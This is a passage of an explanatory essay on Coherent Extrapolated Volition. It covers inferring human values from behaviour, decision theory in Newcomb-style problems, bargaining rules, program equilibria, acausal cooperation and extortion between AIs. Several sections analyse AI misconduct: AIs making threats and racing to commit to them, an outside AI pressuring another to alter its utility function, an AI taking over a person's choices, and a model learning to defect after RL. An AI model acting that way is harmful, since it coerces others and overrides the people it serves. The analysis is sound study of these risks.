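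When many theories fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and set of values. By this measure, some absurd accounts of Ruth are very simple. She might value nothing and have a planner that generates her behaviour. She might be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does at each moment. Or she might hate doing exactly what she does and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

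These accounts are short because each adds only a few lines to a program for Ruth's policy. No correct account can be much shorter than that program, since running the planner on the values has to reproduce the policy. A sensible account also has to describe where she goes wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would include many such details. Even if the AI found the sensible account, reversing both the planner and the values would give another of nearly the same length, in which Ruth wants the opposite of what she really wants.

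The argument has some weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and support this with examples rather than a proof. They considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the absurd accounts still did well.

People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI would need some of these too. In Ruth's case, one might be that if people value an act for its own sake, they rarely do so only when it could affect something else they want. This would count against the idea that Ruth loves contested elections, but we would be supplying the assumption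 ourselves rather than learning it from watching her.

Seeing how a person reaches a choice may help us infer their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that only one pair of cards can beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds those two cards. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two wishes are exact opposites in this hand. If we could see her thinking and found that she considered only the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money.

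An extrapolation procedure would have a detailed model of Ruth, so it could check whether she thinks about other voters when she decides. It would still have to identify which activity in her brain represents "people like me", which also requires assumptions. Asking her is a good idea, but it assumes that she knows why she votes.

### Learning how people choose along with what they want

Much recent work replaces the perfectly rational chooser with a more realistic one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can build a list of known biases into the model, but they may leave out important ones. Or the AI can learn people's biases alongside their preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies unless the model limits what errors people can make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make sensible use of limited time and thought, which is a normative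 but plausible assumption.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) applies this idea to memory. It explains apparently irrational behaviour as a sensible response to forgetting, and gives a method for inferring how someone's memory works from what they do. The method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and the researchers think their memory model is probably too simple for sophisticated agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning, so it doesn't assume that people's behaviour follows a fixed policy.

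*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that combines methods from economics and machine learning, reports a 2022 proof about inferring a chooser's rewards by watching it in several environments. If acts have sufficiently different effects in each environment, the inferred rewards will carry over to new ones even if they aren't fully determined. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that varied observations help when the chooser is rational, but they object that we don't know how people fall short of rationality.

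*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, which limits how well anyone can predict what the agent will do in new situations. This is a serious limit for CEV. An AI that recommends films can manage with values that fit the situations it has seen, but CEV depends on what Ruth would want after a thousand years of reflection, and nobody has observed her in that situation.

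### How people actually choose

Some evidence suggests that voters do consider what their own choice indicates about like-minded people. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide an election. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but only under one was a student's own vote a sign that like-minded people were voting too. Students given that theory were more likely to say they would vote. A love of voting for its own sake doesn't explain this difference, because it should have been just as strong in both groups.

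In their other experiment, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with long life expectancies tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it worse. On the second try, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of long life. They behaved like the EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem.

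Support for taking only box B in Newcomb's problem varies widely between groups. In a 2020 survey, 31% of philosophers favoured taking only box B and 40% favoured taking both boxes. Among 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in 1974, 74% preferred taking only box B, as did 65% of the 40 participants in a 1992 experiment.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) reports opposite majorities for two versions of the same story. In the first, 84 of 99 people made the one-box choice, compared with 31 of 92 in the second. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information beforehand. Its comprehension check also covered all four possible outcomes, while the first version's covered only the two in which the machine was right.

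Greene and colleagues think most one-boxers tacitly assume their choice affects the money, because people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal. Thinking about the cases where the machine is wrong weakens that assumption. This is plausible, but the two studies also recruited people from different websites, and each excluded about 70% of participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

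The two-boxers weren't obviously following CDT either. Greene and colleagues asked people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal theorist should hope to have taken one box, since that would almost certainly mean being a millionaire. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second study preferred to learn that they had taken both boxes.

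In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 people, some of them for real money. Box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. When participants believed that an AI had predicted their choice, 41% to 45% took only box B. When they believed that a random device had filled the box, 15% to 26% did. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average.

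At 62% accuracy, an EDT agent would take both boxes, because it would expect 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 from box B alone and $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 from both. It would prefer box B alone only if the accuracy were above two thirds. One-boxers and two-boxers had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so many of the one-boxers were probably not calculating as EDT prescribes. None of the four decision theories explains why anybody would leave a dollar behind when a random device had filled the box, so an AI that assumed these people were rational would have to infer that they disliked getting the dollar.

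Naito and Shirado argue that the AI's prediction changed how people reasoned rather than what they wanted, partly because participants seldom gave a preference for one option as the reason for their choice. They fitted a model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning, and found that the prediction shifted people towards evidential reasoning. An AI learning human values could use a similar model and estimate the mixture along with the values.

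One choice can also fit several non-causal rules. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few one-boxers in an undergraduate class reasoned evidentially. Instead, they argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there. Many agreed that this would also be a reason to leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent, which an EDT agent would never do.

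### Whether a decision theory can be mistaken

Suppose the AI has somehow found out how Omar makes decisions and knows that he would take only box B. The definition of CEV leaves open whether his decision theory is an error that the extrapolation procedure should correct, like Fred's belief about the diamond, or part of what he cares about.

The case for treating Omar's decision rule as an error is that he wants money and uses the rule only to get it. People who argue about Newcomb's problem also try to show one another what is rational, rather than treating it as a matter of taste. On this view, the procedure should keep Omar's wish for money and replace a faulty rule with the correct one.

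On the other view, Omar may endorse his rule. He might think that a decent person acts as they would want everyone like them to act, and vote, keep promises and take one box for that reason. If the procedure replaced this rule, it would no longer be extrapolating Omar's values.

The outcome for Omar depends on why he takes one box. In the table, the designers who treat his decision rule as an error have chosen CDT as the correct rule. Whether or not designers treat his rule as an error, the procedure first corrects any false beliefs he has.

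| Why Omar takes only box B | What he does now if he can see that both boxes are full | Extrapolated choice in the ordinary problem, if his rule is an error | Extrapolated choice in the ordinary problem, if his rule is part of what he cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| He tacitly believes that his choice affects box B | takes both | both boxes | both boxes |
| He treats his choice as evidence of what is in box B | takes both | both boxes | one box |
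| He thinks it best to be committed to one box | takes one | both boxes | one box |
| He dislikes taking the extra $1,000 | takes one | one box | one box |

The two views agree about the tacit false belief, which Greene and colleagues think is common. They also agree about the dislike of taking the money, because it is a value and not a decision rule. They disagree about an Omar who has all the facts right and still takes one box. If the designers had chosen FDT as the correct rule, the procedure would leave this Omar's choice unchanged and correct causal theorists instead.

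That is the main weakness of treating his rule as an error. Fred can open box A and see that the diamond isn't there, but when Omar opens box B he finds a million dollars, which causal theorists also expected. Philosophers who know every detail of the problem still disagree. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* notes that philosophy undergraduates start out roughly evenly divided, while professional philosophers lean towards two boxes and LessWrong's readers towards one. So we can't assume that knowing more would lead everyone to the same rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that rational people needn't maximise expected utility at all.

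Correcting people's decision rules can also justify a lot of interference. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI that judges a person to be bad at pursuing their own values can score higher by those values if it takes over the person's choices. They admit that their model does not yet account for self-determination.

But the procedure can't treat every habit of choosing as something the person cares about. A student who always leaves revision until the last night probably doesn't value the panic. Counting every habit as a value would imply that people want exactly what they already do, and that Fred wants box A. The procedure can't treat every habit as an error either, because then there would be no values left to extrapolate. Both are among the absurd accounts that simplicity fails to rule out.

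A compromise is to correct Omar's factual beliefs, explain to him how he makes decisions, and keep his decision rule if he still endorses it. The student would probably give up the late nights, and Omar might well keep taking one box. This seems better than having designers pick a rule for everyone, and it fits the part of CEV about being more the people we wished we were.

Even so, the answer may depend on how the questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects how people describe their values.

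Omar would also have to use some decision rule to judge his decision rule. If he began as a strict causal reasoner, he would settle on son-of-CDT and still take both boxes if the predictor had studied him before he started reflecting. If he began as an evidential reasoner, he would take one box even then. Even if the procedure gave both versions of Omar the same facts and time to think, they would end up with different rules.

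## How the extrapolated people reach agreement

What Ruth and Omar would each want on reflection may differ. An AI following CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, it should protect people from an AI that turns them into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that. It should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would still disagree about them.

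An AI can leave a disagreement about pizza alone because people can order their own. But Ruth and Omar share one park. Omar wants floodlights installed on the pitch and Ruth wants darkness for the birds, so if the AI does nothing, Ruth gets what she wants.

Some conflicts disappear on reflection. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Each assumes one can gain only what the other loses, until they realise the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni argue that this is typical when both sides work out their values in more detail. Omar might realise that he needs light only on the grass, and shaded lamps would then suit both him and Ruth. But if he wanted the birds gone, no lamp would suit them both, however long they reflected.

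### Three rules for settling what is left

Suppose shaded lamps aren't available and these are the options, with utilities for each resident:

| | Ruth | Omar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park stays as it is | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Lights until nine, no Sunday matches | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Lights until ten, no Sunday matches | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Lights until midnight, Sunday matches continue | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The AI could act only on unanimous wishes. Ruth and Omar both think either nine o'clock or ten o'clock would be better than the park's current arrangement, but they disagree about which is best, so this rule doesn't select a time. Requiring unanimity also gives everyone a veto, which is most useful to people who already like things as they are.

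The AI could instead maximise a weighted sum of utilities. With equal weights it picks midnight, and Ruth gets nothing. The result depends on how the AI compares one person's utilities with another's. If its scale doubled Ruth's utilities, ten o'clock would win with 21, ahead of nine o'clock with 20 and midnight with 16.

A third rule is the Nash bargain, applied between people instead of value hypotheses. If the disagreement point is the park as it is, the product of the gains is 1 × 5 = 5 for ten o'clock and 2 × 2 = 4 for nine, so the AI picks ten. Rescaling Ruth's utilities makes no difference, but changing the disagreement point can. Suppose Omar would lose his place in the team if the talks failed, making failure worth 0 to him instead of 4. The products would then be 2 × 6 = 12 for nine o'clock and 1 × 9 = 9 for ten, so the AI would pick nine, which is worse for Omar.

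### Why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for weighted sums. He proved that when people have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy (one that can't be changed to help someone without hurting someone else) maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that this fails when people's beliefs differ.

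Their example is a cake whose colour nobody has seen yet. For Ruth and Omar, we can replace the cake with a spare strip of land that the AI will assign on 2 May. Each values the whole strip at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ruth thinks the probability of rain on 1 May is 0.9, and Omar thinks it is 0.1. The rain won't affect the land or what either of them could do with it.

If the AI divides the strip, each gets 20. But it could promise the whole strip to Ruth if it rains and to Omar if it doesn't. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the promise.

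An AI with fixed weights can't make this promise. If Ruth's weight is *r* and Omar's is 1 − *r*, giving her everything scores 30*r*, giving him everything scores 30(1 − *r*), and dividing the strip scores 20. Regardless of the weather, the AI gives Ruth everything if *r* is above 2/3, gives Omar everything if *r* is below 1/3, and divides the strip in between. Even if it used the weather to break an exact tie, at least one of them would expect no more than 20.

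To get the better policy, the weights have to change with events. Let w₁ and w₂ be the starting weights, and let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that Ruth and Omar gave to what the AI has observed so far. Critch and Russell's theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it always picks the act *a* with the highest

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a]

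E₁ and E₂ are expected values by Ruth's and Omar's own beliefs. The proof is short:

1. The AI can choose between policies at random, so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. Because of this, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights.
2. Ruth's expected utility is an average over what the AI might observe, weighted by her probabilities: E₁[U₁] = Σₒ P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o]. The same goes for Omar and his.
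3. The total therefore has a separate part for each observation, and the AI maximises the total by maximising each part. Each part is the formula above.

Suppose Ruth and Omar start with weights of 0.5 each, and it rains. Ruth's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Omar's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Ruth the whole strip now scores 27, dividing it scores 20, and giving it to Omar scores 3. If they had given rain the same probability, as in Harsanyi's case, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor and rescaling would have returned them to 0.5.

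Small disagreements add up. If Ruth gives every day a 0.55 chance of rain and Omar gives it 0.45, and it rains on 201 days of the year, Omar's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.0006.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that, with two people, a policy of serving one and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. Equal weights for everyone alive are perhaps the most obvious choice, but a commenter on Arbital's entry objected that they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes them a poor way to avoid a conflict over AI. The rich might want weights based on present influence, and people with many children might want future generations to count.

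### The same agreement seen from inside

When it rains, the AI keeps following the policy that, before 1 May, maximised w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] with the original weights, as an updateless agent does. The weights seem to shift only to someone who looks at the AI's choices one at a time.

Critch shows that the AI acts as if a coin flip at the start had decided whether Ruth or Omar is the one whose beliefs about the world are true and whose wishes are the right ones to serve. Rain is evidence for Ruth's beliefs, so it also seems to support her wishes. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked like this might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world.

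For Omar, the rain is like the coin landing heads in counterfactual mugging. He gives up half a strip of land, worth 20 to him, because he would have had all of it if the day had been dry. He accepts this if he reasons updatelessly, but if he reconsiders after the rain, he may well call it unfair. He wants the land as much as ever, and being wrong about the weather doesn't make his wishes matter less. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people still uphold them after the bets are settled. Even if Omar reasoned causally, he would have a motive to bind himself beforehand, because his promise gets Ruth to agree. Without a binding promise, he would try to reopen the deal on 2 May.

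Omar's better complaint is that, whatever the true chance of rain, the promise gives him and Ruth 30 between them, while dividing the strip gives them 40. They could each expect 27 only because at least one of them was wrong about the chance of rain. This is a strong objection to letting extrapolated people bet in this way, because CEV is meant to correct people's mistakes before acting on their wishes. If Ruth and Omar knew everything the AI knew about the weather, they might give rain the same probability, and fixed weights would then be enough.

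The theorem matters for disagreements that remain after this correction. Critch and Russell assume that each person already knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change their mind. Extrapolated people could be in that position if they started from different priors and the evidence didn't settle the question. It seems better to inform people before fixing an agreement, because otherwise the procedure will lock in bets on facts that it could have told them.

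### Holding out and settling

People who share all their beliefs can still fail to agree, so it matters which decision theory the procedure ascribes to them. The parable *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* uses a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they named; otherwise both get nothing. Suppose each number is a count of summer evenings, which Ruth wants dark and Omar wants lit.

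If Omar is a causal reasoner, he treats Ruth's number as fixed. If he expects her to ask for 4, he asks for 6, and if he expects 2, he asks for 8. Any split that adds up to 10 is stable once both expect it. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that they won't back down, but if both hold out for 6, they get nothing.

Suppose they know that they reason in the same way about the same problem. Each can then expect the other to ask for the same number, so someone who asks for *x* evenings gets them if *x* is 5 or less and gets nothing otherwise. Both therefore ask for 5. As in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, evidential and functional reasoners can use this argument, but causal ones cannot.

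People who see the likeness may still disagree. Ruth may think five evenings each is fair, while Omar thinks he should have eight because he has 21 fellow players to think of. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt incompatible policies, much as people with different ideas of fairness do. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that updateless agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, which can also lead to incompatible policies.

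The second of these essays also points out that causal reasoners can cooperate if they can read each other's code. Omar could adopt the rule "ask for 5 if Ruth's rule does the same, and otherwise ask for 8", and Ruth could adopt a matching one. An extrapolation procedure could let its simulated people read one another's code. Ascribing CDT to them would then do less damage, although they would still have to agree on 5 as the amount to ask for.

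If the procedure uses a trained AI model to simulate people, the training could also change how the simulated people bargain. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a language model favored causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning in games against its copy. Mutual cooperation earns each player a point, mutual defection earns nothing, and a lone defector gains two points while the other player loses one. If the training grades each attempt by its average result against other attempts in the same group, defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the rest of the group did. A simulated Ruth who had picked up this habit might refuse a compromise that the real Ruth would accept.

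### When the disagreement point rewards harm

A bargain also depends on the disagreement point, which is what the procedure assumes would happen if the talks failed. Suppose a deal on lights and matches would be worth $200 to Ruth and Omar together, and they can pay each other. Omar could also leave the floodlights on all night, which would cost him $20 in electricity and which Ruth would pay $1,000 to prevent. Under the rule, they make the best deal and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

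| If the talks fail | Ruth's disagreement payoff | Omar's disagreement payoff | Ruth's final payoff | Omar's final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar leaves the lights off | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Omar leaves the lights on all night | −$1,000 | −$20 | −$390 | $590 |
| Omar finds something ten times worse for Ruth, also for $20 | −$10,000 | −$20 | −$4,890 | $5,090 |

Omar gains $490 just by being able to switch the lights on. He never has to do it, and he would gain more if he found a nastier threat. Diffractor, who also discovered the problem of nosy values, describes this incentive in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*.

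Diffractor proposes a different disagreement point, where each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. Omar wouldn't spend $20 to annoy Ruth if there were no bargain to win, so only the first row of the table qualifies. But there are usually many such points, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them or to extend the idea to large groups.

A commenter raised a more basic objection. Saying that Omar wouldn't use the lights assumes that he will reconsider once the talks have failed. An updateless Omar could adopt a policy of carrying out his threat because doing so would get him a better deal. Whether it would depends on Ruth, since an updateless Ruth could adopt a policy of never giving in. If both adopted these policies, the lights would ruin her pond and he would have to pay for the electricity. The commenter also noted that the new rule gives people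 a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. If Omar came to love bright lights at night, leaving them on would no longer count as a threat.

### Keeping harmful wishes out of the bargain

People may disagree about what they want, and some might want to harm others for its own sake. Arbital's entry suggests settling disagreements with a parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom proposed for uncertainty between moral theories. Everyone has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as if one vote drawn at random would decide the outcome, although it won't. Under plain majority rule, 51% could do anything to the other 49%, but in this parliament a minority has a chance of winning that it can trade. A small group that cared intensely about animals could give way on other matters to protect them.

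Cederborg (2023) found in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the imaginary lottery gives enormous power to people who sincerely want others to suffer. In a note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted the point and gave an example. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do better to hand over the whole future and be left with nothing, which is worth 0.

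Cederborg shows that the bargain can be much worse than nothing. Suppose the fanatics are one person in a million, and the worst they would do is a billion times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth about −999 to everyone else, so their delegates would agree to a punishment worth −900. The fanatics aren't bluffing, so a rule against empty threats wouldn't stop them. Their power comes from a disagreement point that gives them a chance of controlling the AI. If the disagreement point were a world in which nobody controlled the AI, they could do only the harm they can do today. But the rich and powerful would then have their present advantages in the bargain.

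Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI counting it. This excludes the fanatics' wish to punish. It also gives each person some control over which wishes about them the AI adopts, which CEV leaves to billions of other people. The rule needs a careful definition of concern, because an inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture saves souls. Extrapolation should correct that belief if it is a factual mistake. The rule also doesn't cover harm that is only a side effect, such as the harm to Ruth from Omar's wish for floodlights, because that wish isn't about her.

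Arbital's own safeguard screens people's decision processes instead of their preferences. If the project's contributors reject the first result, the procedure runs again without any part of the extrapolation that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The justification is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to disregard others has no grounds to complain when others exclude them. This would remove the fanatics but not Omar, who would treat Ruth decently if he ran the town and threatens her only to get a better deal. To protect Ruth from him, the designers would still have to choose a disagreement point at which the lights are off.

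## Cooperation, threats and prediction by outside agents

The designers can choose a disagreement point for Ruth and Omar because their procedure simulates both, but they can't choose one for an AI that somebody else built. Suppose the AI that runs the sluice upstream works for another town and has different goals. It may be able to predict the park AI, copy it or read its code.

An outside agent like this can make the park AI lose water, money or land while the AI still knows what Ruth and Omar would want. It might also change what the AI believes they would want, which is worse because an AI with the wrong values has no reason to correct them.

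### Programs that read each other

In a dry summer, each AI can spare some water for the other. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2 if both share and 1 if both hoard. If only one hoards, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The AIs aren't copies, so neither can treat its own choice as proof of the other's, but each can read the other's program before deciding.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games like this in 2004 by treating the choice of program as the move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither side would gain by submitting a different one. One example is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two of these share their water and get 2 each, and a side that switched to another program would get at most 1. The arrangement is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*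 (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

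The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" can also prove φ. Let A be the statement that the park's program shares, and B that the sluice's program shares. As before, □ means "there is a proof that".

1. The park's program shares if it finds a proof that the sluice's program will, so □B → A.
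2. In the same way, □A → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both share.

Löb's theorem kept the park AI from trusting its successor's proofs, but here it helps the AI to trust a stranger. The two cases differ at step 3. These programs were written to act on proofs that they share, so proving that they share makes it true, which isn't the case for a proof that concrete is good for a pond.

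FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different proof systems. One weakness is that FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for staying mild. If Ruth would care about the harmless cooperator's welfare, though, the payoffs would have to include that concern, and the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

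Even a CDT agent has a reason to submit FairBot, because the program it submits causally affects what the other side does after reading it. If the sluice AI has already read an earlier copy, the decision theories disagree again.

Barasz and colleagues admit that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and that the proof searches could take impossibly long. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied a more realistic case, in which each program gets only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where programs with higher payoffs become more common. They used the proof assistant Lean to check the theory of programs with a limited proof search. According to *Evaluating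 LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models can already write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. Proving anything about an AI that extrapolates a whole town's wishes would be much harder.

If the search fails, both AIs hoard and each gets 1 instead of 2, so they lose only water. Barasz and colleagues also leave open how such programs should divide a gain when several divisions are possible, and a failure there would also mean a loss only of resources.

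The danger to the AI's values comes from agents that reward something other than behaviour. Barasz and colleagues note that a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code. The sluice AI could offer to share water only if the park AI gives the sluice AI's aims a tenth of the weight in its utility function. The park AI might accept if the water is worth enough by its present values. The theorems about trusting successors assume that only behaviour matters, so they exclude such offers. It would be safer for the park AI to give up a fixed amount of land or water instead, because every successor would inherit a change to the utility function.

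### Cooperation with agents one never meets

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) asks whether agents can cooperate when they can't exchange programs or anything else. He adapts a game by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Twenty people who reason in similar ways each get a letter. Anyone who replies C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who replies D gets $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone replies C, but only $5 if everyone replies D.

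For a causal reasoner, D is always $5 better. An evidential reasoner also treats its own reply as evidence about the others' replies. If replying C raises the probability that each of the others replies C by *d*, this adds 19 × $2 × *d* = $38*d* to the expected payoff, so C is better when *d* is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld applies this to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many distant civilisations. Some of their members probably reason about such problems much as we do, though we can never meet them. Suppose an agent who cares only about reducing suffering has already removed most of it nearby. It can either remove a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or create something worth 100 to distant agents who value art and knowledge. Some of those agents face the reverse choice. If helping them makes it even slightly more likely that they reduce suffering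 where they are, the agent does better by its own values.

Oesterheld argues that all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that each gains equally. An AI carrying out CEV would therefore have to estimate which beings reason as it does, whether they care about what happens here, and what they value. It would base these estimates almost entirely on theories about how evolution and culture shape values. It would also help some beings who could never help humanity, because its choice to help them may be correlated with the choices of others who can.

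The gain to humanity depends on what the extrapolated people want. If Ruth and Omar care only about Earth, nothing in a distant galaxy can benefit them. If they would want less suffering wherever it occurs, the gain could be enormous.

Causal decision theorists reject the whole argument, and so would any descendant of an agent that uses causal decision theory. Functional decision theory might support it if the theory's logical links extend to minds that are only roughly alike.

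Even an evidential reasoner may doubt that the correlations are strong enough to justify cooperating. Agents who reason exactly like the AI might also share its values, leaving nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that how well an agent reasons doesn't determine what it wants, so some agents should reason alike and want different things. A very weak correlation can also be enough if there are enough agents. With a million other players in the letter game, *d* would have to be only 0.00025 percentage points. But an equally small tendency for others to do the opposite would be a reason not to cooperate, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which tendency exists.

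If the AI is wrong about all this, it gives resources away for nothing. The error is more serious if the AI writes the weighted sum into its own utility function, because it would then keep serving distant beings even if it later concluded that they didn't exist. An AI that treats the arrangement as a policy for satisfying human values can drop it if the reasons for it turn out to be wrong.

### Paying and refusing

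Suppose that each year the sluice AI can threaten to flood the park unless the park AI hands over 30. A flood would leave the residents worse off by 100 and the sluice AI worse off by 10. The sluice AI carries out its threats automatically, so the park AI can't treat them as bluffs.

Once it has received the threat, a CDT agent gives in, because it would lose 30 by giving in and 100 by refusing. An EDT agent does the same, because refusing is no longer evidence that there won't be a threat. The sluice AI can foresee this and gains 30 by making the threat. An updateless agent compares policies instead. If the sluice AI expects a refusal, it would lose 10 and gain nothing by making a threat, so it has no reason to make one.

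Now suppose that the sluice AI can read the park AI's policy but gets it wrong 5% of the time.

| Policy | Years with a threat | Loss in those years | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 95% | 30 | 28.5 |
| Refuse | 5% | 100 | 5 |

Refusing is the better policy as long as the error rate is below 30/130, or about 23%. But about one year in twenty, the agent that refuses lets the park flood when it could have prevented this for 30. Schwarz called FDT's refusal in this kind of case insane.

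A policy of refusing deters threats only if the sluice AI knows about it. If the sluice AI can't read the policy, it will make the threat whenever it estimates the chance of payment at more than one in four, the point where its expected gain (30 × 0.25) equals its expected loss (10 × 0.75). If most AIs pay, an AI that refuses but can't be recognised as a refuser gets a threat every year and loses 100 each time. Refusal also fails to deter anyone who makes threats regardless of the forecast. With the 5% error rate, paying becomes the better policy if such threats come in more than about a quarter of years.

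Payments and floods deplete resources, although a flood might also destroy something irreplaceable. A threat can also distort the extrapolation. Suppose the sluice AI announces that it will flood any park with a pond. An extrapolated Ruth who knows all the relevant facts will know about the threat, and may say she no longer wants a pond. If the AI records this as her value, it will avoid ponds even after the sluice AI has gone. The procedure should therefore determine what she would want if nobody were going to punish the answer, and the AI's decision rule should handle the threat.

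### The race to commit first

Agents can commit to threats as well as to refusals. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will themselves give in to threats that are already in place. Two such agents would therefore each want to commit first. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it at once they crash.

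Which agent commits "first" depends on which commitments each has learned about when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that predicts another in detail may give in to a commitment the other hasn't made yet. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, when they know least.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define bullying by different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose two towns have 100 units of summer water to divide. One town can use at most 50 units and the other can use all 100, and each unit is worth 1 to the town that uses it. If they can't agree, neither gets any.

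The park AI uses the Nash bargain, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and here gives each side 50 units. The sluice AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, which gives the park about 33 units and the other town about 67. Each AI considers its own rule fair and regards a demand for more as bullying. Together they demand about 117 of the 100 units, so they will fight if both have committed to fighting over the difference.

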